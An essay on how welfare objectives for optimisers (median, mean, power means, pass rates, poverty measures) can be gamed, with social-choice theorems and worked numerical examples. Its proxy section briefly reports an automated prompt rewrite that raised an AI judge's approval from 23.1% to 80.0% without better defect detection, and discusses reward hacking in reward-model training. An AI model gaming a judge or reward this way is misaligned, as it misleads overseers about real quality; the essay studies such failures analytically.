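# Welfare objectives for optimisers: how the choice of statistic and the use of proxies go wrong

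## What a welfare objective has to specify

A welfare objective is a number that represents how well a group of people is doing and that an optimiser is meant to raise. The optimiser searches the available actions for those that increase the number. It may be a government department, an algorithm that ranks social media posts, or the process that trains an AI system. The essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimisation more broadly, as a physical process that moves some part of the world towards a small set of target states, from many starting points and despite disturbances. Under this definition, no one inside the process has to understand the goal.

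A department or a machine might be told to "make the typical person as well off as possible". This harmless-sounding instruction does not define a number to maximise until someone decides whom to count, what to measure about each person, how to combine the measurements, and how to weigh uncertain outcomes. Two departments that made these choices differently could both follow the instruction in good faith and adopt opposite policies.

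### Four choices

Welfare economists have a framework with the same parts. Adler's *Measuring Social Welfare* describes a measure of individual well-being, a rule for ranking outcomes, and an "uncertainty module" for policies whose results nobody can predict with confidence. A later article by Adler on health policy also lists the population whose well-being the decision-maker considers. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar list for AI systems that learn their ethics from society. Their designers face decisions about standing (whose views to include), measurement and aggregation.

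An objective based on the "typical" person must specify which people it covers. A city could count its citizens, its residents, or everyone who works there. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to travel. The passengers benefit from speed, but much of the harm from energy use and pollution falls on people outside the car, who have no say. Leaving out children under 15 would exclude about a quarter of humanity. Baum also argues that designers cannot leave this decision to the AI system, because any procedure for deciding who counts must start with the views of some group. For example, American women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

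The next decision is what to measure. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists of good experiences, satisfied preferences, or goods such as health that benefit people whatever they feel about them. Adler's framework accepts any of these theories, provided it allows welfare to be compared between people. Without such comparisons, nobody can say who is in the middle or who is worst off. Practical work uses narrower measures. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) lists the quantity of resources a person receives, the financial benefit of those resources and, in health, years of life adjusted for their quality.

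Even when the concept of welfare is settled, the method of measuring it can change the result. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records her driving will learn to speed, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will learn to save energy. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, in which the estimated rates ranged from −6% to infinity. Some of that spread reflects differences in what participants were asked to value, but much of it appears to come from the studies' procedures.

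An aggregation rule is a formula that turns many people's welfare levels into one number. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function when they use it to rank outcomes for a society. The word "typical" suggests the median, the welfare level of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by welfare, though many people would read it as the mean.

Uncertainty complicates any of these rules. In an example from Adler, one policy leaves two people at welfare levels 70 and 30, with a coin toss deciding who gets which, and another gives both people 50 for certain. Each person's expected welfare is 50 under either policy. An analyst who calculates each person's expected welfare and then combines the results across people will rank the policies equally. An analyst who first combines the two people's welfare within each outcome, using a rule that favours equality, will prefer the certain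 50, because the coin toss is sure to leave somebody at 30.

If the certain level is instead 49, both people have better prospects with the coin toss, but the minimum rule favours the certain option, which guarantees a minimum of 49, while the coin toss gives 30 however it lands. Adler notes that every rule that rewards narrowing the gap between people faces this conflict. Adler prefers to judge by outcomes but grants that this is open to dispute. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when generative AI tools should ask their users for clarification, scores the welfare of realised outcomes, so a user who receives a poor answer counts as no better off for having had a good chance of a better one.

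### Five people, five summaries

Different aggregation rules can give different results for the same welfare levels. Suppose that five people have levels of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, on a scale that allows comparisons between them and has a meaningful zero. The mean and median are both 6, and the minimum is 2. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the levels, 3,840, which is about 5.2. The harmonic mean is 5 divided by the sum of the reciprocals (one half, one quarter and so on), which is about 4.4.

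Then let the worst-off person drop from 2 to 1, with nobody else affected.

| Aggregation rule | Levels 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Levels 1, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5.8 | −3% |
| Median | 6 | 6 | none |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | −50% |
| Geometric mean | 5.2 | 4.5 | −13% |
| Harmonic mean | 4.4 | 3.0 | −30% |

One person's welfare has halved, from 2 to 1, but the median has not changed. The mean falls slightly, by the same amount as if the best-off person had dropped from 10 to 9. The geometric and harmonic means fall further for the first loss than for the second. If the best-off person had lost the unit instead, these two means would have fallen only to about 5.1 and 4.3.

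Four of these rules belong to a single family, the power mean, which *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses to cover a range of views about fairness. The formula raises each person's level to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Lowering *p* therefore shifts weight towards the people with the least. The median is not in this family, because it depends only on the value for the middle-ranked person, not on how far above or below that value everyone else is.

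### A wrong rule and a bad measure

A welfare objective can fail in two different ways, one of which can occur even with perfect data. Suppose a department could measure everyone's welfare directly and without error, and used the median as its objective. If the worst-off person's welfare fell from 2 to 1, the median would stay at 6, so the objective would not reflect the loss.

Suppose instead that the department wants to protect the worst-off and rightly chooses the minimum, but can observe only income. Income is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that an optimiser raises in place of what people really want. The worst-off person takes a second job at night. Her income rises from 2 to 3, so the department records an improvement, but the damage to her health lowers her welfare from 2 to 1. A more egalitarian formula would not correct this error, just as better surveys would not help the department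 that chose the median.

Proxies are hard to avoid. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points to limits of time and money. A standardised test, for example, can hold only so many questions, and evidence about long-term results arrives too late to guide current decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if a proxy and the goal are positively correlated in existing data, the policy with the highest proxy score may not be the best one. For example, income and welfare may rise together across a population even though night work raises income without raising welfare.

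Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, observes that a score which overstates quality by the same amount everywhere still ranks the options correctly. Errors that differ from one option to the next are more harmful, because a search for the highest score tends to favour whatever the measure overrates. This is one source of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target.

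Manheim (2023) draws a similar distinction in *Building less-flawed metrics*, tracing some failures to poor data or a weak link between metric and goal, and others to goals that are unknown, incoherent or in conflict. Education has both problems. People want schools to produce employable graduates, curious minds and informed citizens, among other things, and the available metrics, such as grade averages, correlate poorly with long-term outcomes. Manheim considers a metric built on incompatible goals often worse than no metric. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification of faulty objectives for AI systems by Pan and colleagues, which likewise separates wrong weights on the right ingredients from a wrong ingredient. The classification also includes errors of scope, where the objective covers too little of what matters.

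Real objectives usually contain both a questionable measure and a questionable rule for combining it across people. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives gross domestic product (GDP) as an example of a proxy for welfare, and test scores as a proxy for education. GDP per head measures output, which is only loosely related to how people's lives go, and because it is a mean, it doesn't show who receives the output. A school's pass rate is based on test scores but counts only whether each pupil passed.

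How much damage these flaws do depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely an optimiser searches for ways to raise its objective. Competition supplies this pressure among institutions, as *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) argues. Developers can apply it to a language model by adjusting the model's parameters, by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, or by repeatedly rewriting the model's standing instructions.

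Gaming a measure means raising its value without the improvement it is supposed to indicate, whether or not anyone intends to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a deliberate case in Hanoi, where residents responded to a bounty on rat tails by cutting off the tails and releasing the rats. Wahi reports an unplanned case in software, in which one automated change to a model's instructions raised the share of its explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

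### Objectives in use

Governments commonly judge poverty programmes by the share of people below an income line, and school systems set targets for the share of pupils who pass. Feed-ranking algorithms work at a larger scale, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that many researchers model recommendation as showing users the items they are most likely to engage with, on the presumption that people find those items the most rewarding. Language models acquire an objective during training, when people compare pairs of answers and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores the language model's outputs. Developers then train the language model to raise that score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as aggregating diverse and context-dependent human values into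 a single number, a step that involves an aggregation rule even if nobody chose one.

In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that researchers should state such choices openly. They write social welfare as the average, across the population, of *w* times *u*, where *u* is what a person gains from the system's decisions and *w* is the weight the planner gives that person. Training a model for accuracy is a special case in which *u* is 1 for anyone whose prediction is correct and 0 for everyone else, and every weight is 1. A wrong prediction then lowers welfare by the same amount whoever receives it. Choosing accuracy as the objective is therefore a value judgement about who should get correct predictions when not everyone can.

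Rosenfeld and Xu's main illustration is a school with money to help some students pass an exit exam. The school trains a model on past participants to predict which students the help will work for, and admits new students accordingly. Accuracy does not measure which students receive help or how much passing would matter to each of them. Some chosen students may decline, leaving places empty, and competition for places rewards those who are better at appearing qualified. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that better data and methods will not eventually solve such problems, because scarcity is inherent in any social system. Better predictions would not increase the number of places in the programme.

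The case for openness is strongest when the fault lies in the aggregation rule rather than the measure, because people can dispute weights only if they can see them. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that designers may specify the wrong welfare function, and list Goodhart's law among the failures that still need study. Publishing a target may even make gaming easier. Manheim counts secrecy among the possible remedies, because candidates for tenure have less scope to distort their work if they do not know which metrics a committee will use. But secrecy also raises concerns about fairness and trust.

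Economists have mostly asked which rule is fairest. They take people's welfare levels as given and use formal requirements, called axioms, to test whether a rule ranks them acceptably. For an optimiser, we must also ask whether the rule still gives good results when something is searching for the easiest way to raise its value. The median is the same for 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 1, 4, 6, 8, 10. This is a defect in a ranking, and it also lets an optimiser take a unit from the worst-off person without lowering the median. If the optimiser can give that unit to the person in the middle, the levels become 1, 4, 7, 8 and 10, and the median rises to 7 while the mean stays at 6. The minimum would fall from 2 to 1, but it depends on one person's measured welfare, so a single bad measurement can misdirect all of the optimiser's effort.

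The people who choose the rule can also bias its outcome. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, notes that there are several ethically defensible ways to decide whom to count, what to measure and how to combine the results. Designers could work out which option gives the outcome they already want, then defend that option on principle.

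## Why people choose the median, and what it leaves out

A few very high incomes can pull a country's mean income well above what most households have. The median avoids this because it doesn't change when the richest households get richer. In *The Median Is the Message*, Birdsall and Meyer (2014) therefore want development agencies to publish median household consumption per person, taken from surveys, alongside GDP per head and poverty rates.

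### The household in the middle

Their country figures, mostly from surveys between 2007 and 2011, show how far median consumption can diverge from national totals. By national income per head, Angola was close to the World Bank's upper-middle-income group. Its median consumption was $1.40 a day, and more than two-thirds of Angolans lived on less than $2. The Philippines had about half of Angola's income per head, but its median was about 70% higher. Among countries with a median of about $3 a day, or roughly $1,000 a year, GDP per head ranged from around $2,000 in Cameroon to over $8,000 in Saint Lucia. At a GDP of about $6,000 per head, the median was just over $3 a day in China and just over $9 in Ukraine. (The consumption and GDP figures are in 2005 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.)

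The choice of statistic explains only part of these gaps. GDP covers everything a country produces, including investment and exports, while the surveys cover what households consume. Moving from GDP per head to median consumption therefore changes what is measured as well as the statistic, and Birdsall and Meyer acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable. Incomes within a country are usually roughly lognormally distributed, and a typical developing country has a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of about 0.4. Together these imply a mean about 1.3 times the median. Saint Lucia's GDP per head was about eight times its median consumption, so most of that gap must come from what GDP measures.

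The median is also easy to compare with a poverty line. In Ghana, Haiti, India and Kenya it was below $2 a day, so at least half the population was below a $2 poverty line. In Mexico, where the median was about $7, it still shows whether ordinary households are gaining, even though most of them are already above the lowest poverty lines.

Birdsall and Meyer overstate their case, however, when they write that the median by definition reflects gains for the entire bottom half of a population. In the earlier five-person example, the two worst-off could rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5 without changing the median. Their more modest proposal, to use the median as a supplement to poverty and inequality statistics, is easier to defend because a reader with all three would notice a change at the bottom. If the median were an optimiser's only objective, that change would have no effect on its score.

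### A statistic that needs only a ranking

Consumption can be measured in dollars, but happiness has no natural unit. Suppose three people in each of two towns rate their happiness from 0 to 10. The answers are 5, 6 and 7 in the first town and 4, 5 and 10 in the second. The second town has the higher mean, 6.3 against 6. But we can't tell from the survey how much happier a person who answers 10 is than a person who answers 7. If we relabel the 10 as an 8, everyone keeps the same place in the order, but the second town's mean drops to 5.7, below the first town's. The medians remain 6 in the first town and 5 in the second.

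Bond and Lang, in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), showed that comparisons of mean happiness in real surveys are open to this kind of reversal. Chen, Oparina, Powdthavee and Srisuma replied in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2022) that researchers should compare medians, using median regression, because rescaling the answers doesn't change which median is higher, as long as the answers stay in the same order. Many surveys offer only a few answers, such as "very happy" and "pretty happy", so the middle person in both groups often gives the same one. To tell which median is higher, researchers then have to model how happiness varies among people who chose the same answer.

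The rescaling must also be the same for everyone. If people in one town say "7" for a level of contentment that people in the other would call "5", medians mislead just as means do. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, formally distinguish a single rescaling applied to everyone, which preserves comparisons between people, from a separate rescaling for each person, which destroys them. They prove that a rule that treats people alike and gives the same ranking under any set of separate rescalings must rate all outcomes as equally good.

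Any quantile needs only a ranking on one common scale, so this argument alone supports the tenth percentile as well as it supports the median. In *Quantiles and Medians*, Chambers proves roughly the converse, that a summary must be a quantile if it is unaffected by order-preserving rescaling and respects improvements in the whole distribution. To get the median, Chambers adds a symmetry requirement: turning the scale upside down, so that it measures misery instead of happiness, should only reverse the sign of the answer. This is reasonable for a neutral description of a population but less obviously right for a welfare objective, since many people think the worst-off deserve more attention than the best-off.

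### Why comparing levels alone puts one rank in charge

A theorem that Gevers published in 1979 and Roberts in 1980 gives the argument from rankings its strongest form. Suppose we can say who is better off than whom, but not by how much. D'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, states the result for rules that rank all possible distributions of welfare consistently and use no information except people's welfare levels. The theorem has three conditions:

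- **Strong Pareto:** an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person has which level.
- **Co-ordinality:** the ranking stays the same if we apply one order-preserving rescaling to everyone's levels.

Any rule that meets all three must follow a single fixed rank. Write $u_{(r)}$ for the welfare of the *r*-th worst-off person in outcome *u*. Then there is some rank *r*, the same for every comparison, such that

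$$u_{(r)} > v_{(r)} \;\Rightarrow\; u \text{ is better than } v.$$

For example, suppose one outcome gives two people levels of 1 and 9, and another gives them 3 and 5. The sum favours the first outcome, by 10 to 8. Now relabel the 9 as 5.1, which preserves the order of all four levels. The sum then favours the second outcome, by 8 to 6.1. Because relabelling can stretch or shrink any gain, a rule that gives the same answer under every such relabelling cannot weigh the size of one person's gain against the size of another's loss. It must always favour the outcome that is better for the lower position, or always the one that is better for the higher position.

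The theorem does not determine what happens when two outcomes tie at the chosen rank. The plain median ranks any two outcomes with equal medians as equally good, so it violates strong Pareto and falls outside the theorem. The theorem does cover a modified version that compares the medians first and, if they are equal, compares the worst-off, then the second worst-off, and so on. The best-known rule of this type is leximin, which starts with the worst-off person and moves up one rank at a time until the outcomes differ. Leximax starts with the best-off and moves down.

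*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) shows that leximin is the only rule that meets the three conditions above and three more. The ranking of two outcomes must depend only on people's welfare in those two outcomes, people whose welfare is the same in both must not affect the ranking, and the rule must not be leximax.

The median fails the condition about unaffected people, even with tie-breaks, because its ranking of two policies can depend on the welfare of someone who fares the same under both. Suppose one policy gives Ana 4 and Ben 5, another gives Ana 2 and Ben 9, and Carl's welfare is the same under both. If Carl is at 0, the medians are 4 and 2, so the first policy ranks higher. If Carl is at 10, the medians are 5 and 9, so the second ranks higher.

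The theorem makes the median look moderate to someone who accepts only comparisons of welfare levels, because the objective must follow a single rank and the middle one is less extreme than the bottom or the top. But the theorem can also be a reason to reject the restriction to levels. Most people believe they can judge that losing a home is a greater loss than missing a meal, even when the losses fall on different people. If a planner can compare the sizes of gains and losses across people, but not their levels, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that strong Pareto, anonymity and the independence condition lead to the sum of welfare instead. They also regard any difference in how hard the two kinds of information are to obtain as illusory once a planner is willing to compare people at all.

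### Resistance to false reports

Richer households tend to understate their income in surveys by more than other households do. This hardly affects the median, which Birdsall and Meyer count as an advantage. A wealthy household that reports only half its income will usually still report more than the household in the middle.

The same property discourages deliberate exaggeration. Suppose five residents setting a park's budget want to spend 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 thousand dollars. The mean and the median are both 6. If the resident who wants 10 claims to want 30, the mean rises to 10, the amount she wants, but the median stays at 6. She could move the median only by claiming to want less than 6, which would take the budget further from what she wants.

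Moulin's 1980 paper *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* showed that the median is strategyproof, meaning nobody can ever do better by misreporting, when each person has one favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. The same is true of every other fixed rank, including the lowest request, so strategyproofness is not a reason to prefer the median. The median's advantage over the other ranks is that it tolerates more errors. One absurdly low report is enough to set the minimum, but three out of five reports would have to be false to push the median outside the range of the honest ones.

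This protection weakens when people report how well off they would be under several policies. Suppose three people would have levels of 4, 5 and 9 under policy A and, in the same order, 3, 6 and 8 under policy B. The medians are 5 and 6, so a median rule chooses B. The third person prefers A. She can't change either median by overstating her welfare, because she is already above both. But if she claims that B would leave her at 0, the median for B falls to 3 and the rule chooses A.

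*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for AI systems that learn from people's comparisons of possible outputs. It assumes that each person, or labeller, values an output as a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights. In one example, the first labeller cares only about feature one and the second only about feature two. Output A scores ½ on both features, while output B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both labellers report honestly, a system that maximises total reported value picks A, which has a total of 1 against ¾ for B. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike feature two as strongly as the second likes it, their reports on that feature cancel out and the system picks B. This raises the first labeller's value from ½ to ¾ and lowers the true total from 1 to ¾.

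In the worst case, one such labeller can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. Complete protection can also greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labellers, any fully strategyproof method may achieve only 1/*k* of the best achievable average welfare. Their proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's voting theorem, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can serve everyone else very badly.

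Their own proposal, the "pessimistic median", settles for approximate protection. The algorithm estimates each labeller's weights, along with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature separately. It then chooses the behaviour that scores best under the least favourable weights within those margins. This works if the system can adjust each feature independently of the others, which is a strong assumption. A labeller's possible gain from lying then shrinks as the number of comparisons per labeller, *n*, increases. With *d* features, and leaving aside logarithmic terms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour, the shortfall from the best average welfare is at most of the order of

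$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}.$$

Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second, so a larger panel needs many more comparisons from each member.

The goal in this work is still the highest mean welfare, and the median serves as a safer way to estimate it. The guarantee depends on the median weight settling near the mean weight as the panel grows. That is plausible when people's views are spread evenly around a centre, but it fails when a minority has a strong need that others do not share. Suppose three in every five labellers give no weight to a feature that makes answers readable for blind users, and the other two give it a weight of 10. The median weight is 0 and the mean is 4, and recruiting more labellers in the same proportions would not change either number.

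### Two tests of fairness

Even with perfectly accurate data, the median fails two basic conditions from welfare economics. It violates strong Pareto, satisfying only a weaker version that requires an outcome to count as better when everyone gains. It also violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, counts as an improvement. The table shows changes to the five people who start at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with a median of 6. Each change should count as an improvement under these conditions.

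| Change | New levels | New median | Condition it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst-off person gains 1 and nobody loses | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | Strong Pareto |
| The best-off person gives 1 to the worst-off | 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 | 6 | Pigou–Dalton |
| The middle person gives 1 to the worst-off | 3, 4, 5, 8, 10 | 5 | Pigou–Dalton |

The first two changes leave the median unchanged, and the third lowers it, which is the most serious failure. Some economists use a milder form of Pigou–Dalton, which requires only that such a transfer not make things worse, but the median violates this condition too.

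Breaking ties in favour of the worst-off would fix the median's violation of strong Pareto but little else, because a tie-break applies only when two medians are exactly equal. A rise in the median from 6 to 6.01 would still outweigh any loss to the people below it.

Birdsall and Meyer recognise part of this problem. They suggest the ratio of the mean to the median as a simple measure of inequality, but note that it violates the Pigou–Dalton principle. They also propose that governments aim for median consumption to grow faster than mean consumption. A government could meet that target by taking consumption from the worst-off household and giving it to the middle one, which raises the median without changing the mean.

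### Real losses look like false reports

Statisticians call the median robust because extreme values have little effect on it. This is an advantage when an extreme value is a mistake or a lie, but it hides how somebody is doing when the value is true. If the worst-off person's level is recorded as 1 instead of 2, the median stays the same, whether the cause is a survey error or a policy that really made that person worse off.

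Choosing the median because it is hard to manipulate with false reports does not protect against an optimiser, which changes people's lives rather than the data about them. The optimiser can make some people worse off while the median, calculated from accurate data, still looks healthy.

In distributed machine learning, many phones or hospitals each use their own data to work out how a shared model should change, and a central server combines their proposals. Because some participants might be faulty or hostile, engineers have designed rules that replace the mean with the median or something similar. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022), found that when participants have different kinds of data, these rules discard the minority's data even if there is no attacker. Suppose three participants propose moving a parameter by +1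 and two propose −1. The mean is +0.2, a compromise, but the median is +1, just as it would be without the other two participants.

Their remedy, bucketing, puts the proposals into small random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. Minority data then has some influence on many of the averages, but one attacker can now contaminate a whole group. A server that receives only the numbers can't avoid some trade-off of this kind, because two honest participants with unusual data can send exactly the same proposals as two liars. To tell them apart, the server would need other information, such as a check on where the data came from.

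### The median over uncertain outcomes

An agent can also apply the median to the possible outcomes of a single decision, using probabilities instead of numbers of people. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and judges each option by the outcome at the 50% point. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives a formal account of this rule and of the same rule at other quantiles. At the lowest quantile the agent judges every option by its worst possible outcome, and at the highest by its best. These rules need only a ranking of outcomes, and rare extremes do not affect the intermediate ones. Rostek warns against using them where the spread of outcomes matters.

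Stuart Armstrong's 2015 post *Median utility rather than mean?* recommends the median as a defence against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for $5 and promises an enormous reward in return. Suppose the reward is worth a thousand trillion dollars and the chance of receiving it is one in a trillion. The expected value is then $1,000, so an agent that maximises expected money hands over the $5. If the agent becomes more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. An agent that maximises the median refuses, because in the median outcome it loses $5 and receives nothing, however large the promised reward.

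One commenter on the post replied that the mean does not need this fix, because a promise's expected value stays small if the promise becomes less believable at least as fast as it becomes more generous. Another objected that this sets the probabilities to suit the desired conclusion and could rule out some enormous outcomes that are real possibilities. The median avoids the dispute, but only by ignoring how good or bad the unlikely outcomes are.

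An agent that maximises the median can also ignore outcomes that are fairly likely. Consider a bet with a 51% chance of gaining 10 and a 49% chance of losing 100. Its expected value is a loss of about 44, but its median is a gain of 10, so the agent accepts. It would also accept if the possible loss were a million, or the end of the world. A commenter described a policy whose three possible outcomes are one pony, two ponies and the conversion of the universe into paperclips. If these are equally likely, the median outcome is one pony.

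Repeating a bet even once can change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent must decide in advance whether to take the same bet twice, with independent results. It has a 26% chance of winning both times, a 24% chance of losing both times and a 50% chance of winning one and losing one. The median is now a loss of 90, so the agent refuses. Armstrong points out that the mean and the median can never differ by more than the standard deviation, which usually becomes small compared with the total over many independent choices of similar size. An agent that maximises the median over a long series will therefore behave much like one that maximises the mean, and would even start to pay the muggers if it faced enough independent muggings.

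This depends on the agent choosing one policy for the whole series. Armstrong's example is wearing a seatbelt. Suppose each car journey without one carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a person will make 400,000 journeys. The lifetime risk is about 33%. If this were the only danger, the median outcome would be survival with or without a seatbelt, so the agent would never accept the slight inconvenience of wearing one. But people face many other small risks, from crossing roads to smoking. If the combined risk exceeds 50%, the agent takes just enough precautions to bring it below 50%. Its everyday behaviour looks almost sensible, but it still accepts a nearly even chance of dying. Armstrong adds that including injuries makes the agent more careful, because it must then also keep the chance of injury below 50%.

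Repetition does not help when a single event affects everyone. If a million people each have an independent 49% chance of losing their home, about 490,000 almost certainly will, and a planner who adds up welfare across people will take those losses into account. A planner who uses the median person's welfare will not, since 51% of people keep their homes. If instead one disaster has a 49% chance of destroying every home, having more people does not average out the risk. The disaster does not happen in the median outcome, so a planner who judges policies by that outcome would spend nothing to prevent it.

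## How an optimiser raises a median or a pass rate

An optimiser can raise a median by moving welfare from people at the bottom to people in the middle.

### The best plan for a median

Suppose there are 2*m* + 1 people, so that the middle person has *m* people below and *m* above. The optimiser can divide a fixed total of welfare, *B*, among them as it likes, except that nobody can fall below a floor, *b*. Call the median *M*. The middle person and the *m* people above each have at least *M*, and the *m* people below each have at least *b*, so

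$$(m+1)M + mb \le B, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad M \le \frac{B-mb}{m+1}.$$

The optimiser reaches this limit by putting *m* people at the floor and dividing what remains equally among the other *m* + 1. No other plan does as well, because if anyone in the lower group had more than the floor, or anyone in the upper group had more than the median, the optimiser could use the excess to raise the median.

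Suppose 101 people all start at level 10, and an optimiser can redistribute the total of 1,010 but can't push anyone below 0. The plan that maximises the median leaves 50 people with nothing and gives the other 51 about 19.8 each. The median nearly doubles and the mean stays at 10, so an official who watched both figures would see no sign of harm. Maximising the median doesn't determine which 50 people lose everything, but if some people are harder to help than others, they are the obvious candidates.

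Many optimisers can hand out new resources but cannot take anything away. Suppose one has 4 new units for five people at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. To raise the median as far as possible, it gives 3 units to the middle person and 1 to the person at 8. The levels become 2, 4, 9, 9 and 10, and the median rises from 6 to 9. The person at 8 receives a unit only because the median cannot pass 8 unless that person does too. The two worst-off people get nothing. All 4 units could have raised both of them to 5, but the median would have stayed at 6.

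The same reasoning applies to any other rank. To raise the level of the *k*-th worst-off of *n* people, the optimiser puts the *k* − 1 people below that rank at the floor and divides what remains equally among the others, who each get (*B* − (*k* − 1)*b*)/(*n* − *k* + 1). The results below are for 101 people who start at 10, with a floor of 0.

| Rank the optimiser raises | People left with nothing | Level of everyone else |
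|---|---|---|
| Worst-off person (the minimum) | 0 | 10 |
| 11th from the bottom (10th percentile) | 10 | 11.1 |
| 26th from the bottom (25th percentile) | 25 | 13.3 |
| 51st from the bottom (the median) | 50 | 19.8 |
| 91st from the bottom (90th percentile) | 90 | 91.8 |
| Best-off person (the maximum) | 100 | 1,010 |

Replacing the median with the tenth percentile cuts the number of people who lose everything from 50 to 10. The optimiser still takes everything from those ten to raise the tenth percentile by 11%.

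### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that a unit taken from one person becomes a unit for somebody else. Real transfers waste some of what they move, but a median maximiser will accept a lot of waste. If it takes 500 units from 50 people and 90% is lost, 50 units reach the other 51 people. The median still rises to about 11, while the mean falls from 10 to about 5.5. The plan fails to raise the median only if nothing gets through, or if the people in the upper group depend on those in the lower one, for instance for their work, and so lose more than they gain.

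The calculation also assumes that raising someone's welfare by a unit always costs the same, but it usually costs more as people become better off. Suppose welfare is the square root of income and everyone starts with an income of 100, and so welfare of 10. If the optimiser moves all the income to 51 people, each has an income of 198 and welfare of about 14.1. The median rises by 41% instead of 98%, and the mean falls from 10 to 7.1. Diminishing returns make the gain in the median smaller, but 50 people still end up with nothing.

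Differences in how many units it takes to help each person have a larger effect, because they can change who gets help. In the five-person example, suppose that helping the middle person takes ten times as many units as helping anyone else. The optimiser would then spend its 4 units on the person at 4, who overtakes the middle person and reaches 8. The levels become 2, 6, 8, 8 and 10, with a median of 8. One of the two worst-off people benefits, but only because moving that person into the upper group takes the fewest units.

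How well a floor protects people depends mostly on its height. With a floor of 8 instead of 0, the best plan for the 101 people raises the median only to about 12, and nobody loses more than 2 units. The optimiser still pushes 50 people down to the floor.

### Counting people above a line

A pass rate is the share of people at or above a fixed line, and a poverty headcount is the share below one. The median is at least 15 exactly when a majority of people are at 15 or above, so an optimiser raises the median by finding the highest line that a majority can reach. To raise a pass rate, it keeps the line fixed and gets as many people as possible to reach it.

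Suppose a government sets a pass line of 15 for the 101 people at level 10, so nobody passes at first. It can redistribute their 1,010 units to bring 67 people up to exactly 15, a pass rate of 66%, and leave the other 34 to share 5 units. Raising someone further above the line doesn't change the pass rate, so the optimiser also has no reason to help people who would pass anyway.

Governments more often have a budget to distribute than a free hand to take from the poor. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, worked out how a government that knows everyone's income should spend such a budget if it wants to minimise a particular measure of poverty. They considered a family of measures that Foster, Greer and Thorbecke had introduced in 1984:

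$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left(\frac{z-y_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*z* is the poverty line, *n* is the size of the population, and the sum runs over the incomes *y* of the *q* poor people. When α is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the formula gives the headcount. When α is 1, it gives the poverty gap, which is the average shortfall as a fraction of the line, counting people who are not poor as having no shortfall. Higher values of α put more weight on large shortfalls. Subramanian (2004) points out in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy with an Egalitarian Constraint* that only the poorest person's income matters as α grows without limit.

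If α is below 1, the government should spend its whole budget on the richest of the poor, lifting as many of them as possible to the poverty line. If α is above 1, it should spend everything on the poorest, raising them to a common level. If α is exactly 1, every division of the money is equally good, provided that nobody receives more than they need to reach the line. The switch is abrupt because a small payment to someone with a shortfall of *g* lowers the measure in proportion to *g* raised to the power α − 1. This effect is slightly larger for the poorest person when α is 1.01 and for the person nearest the line when α is 0.99, and even a slight difference determines where all the money should go. With a headcount, a payment has no effect unless it carries somebody over the line.

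Bourguignon and Fields give an example with a poverty line of $20 and ten poor people in a population of 100. One has $0.10, eight have $10 each and one has $19.90. The budget is $10.10. If the money goes to the poorest first, nine people end up with about $10.02 each. If it goes to the richest of the poor first, the person with $19.90 and one of those with $10 reach $20, and the poorest person still has $0.10. A third option is to spend $0.10 on the person with $19.90 and the remaining $10 on the poorest.

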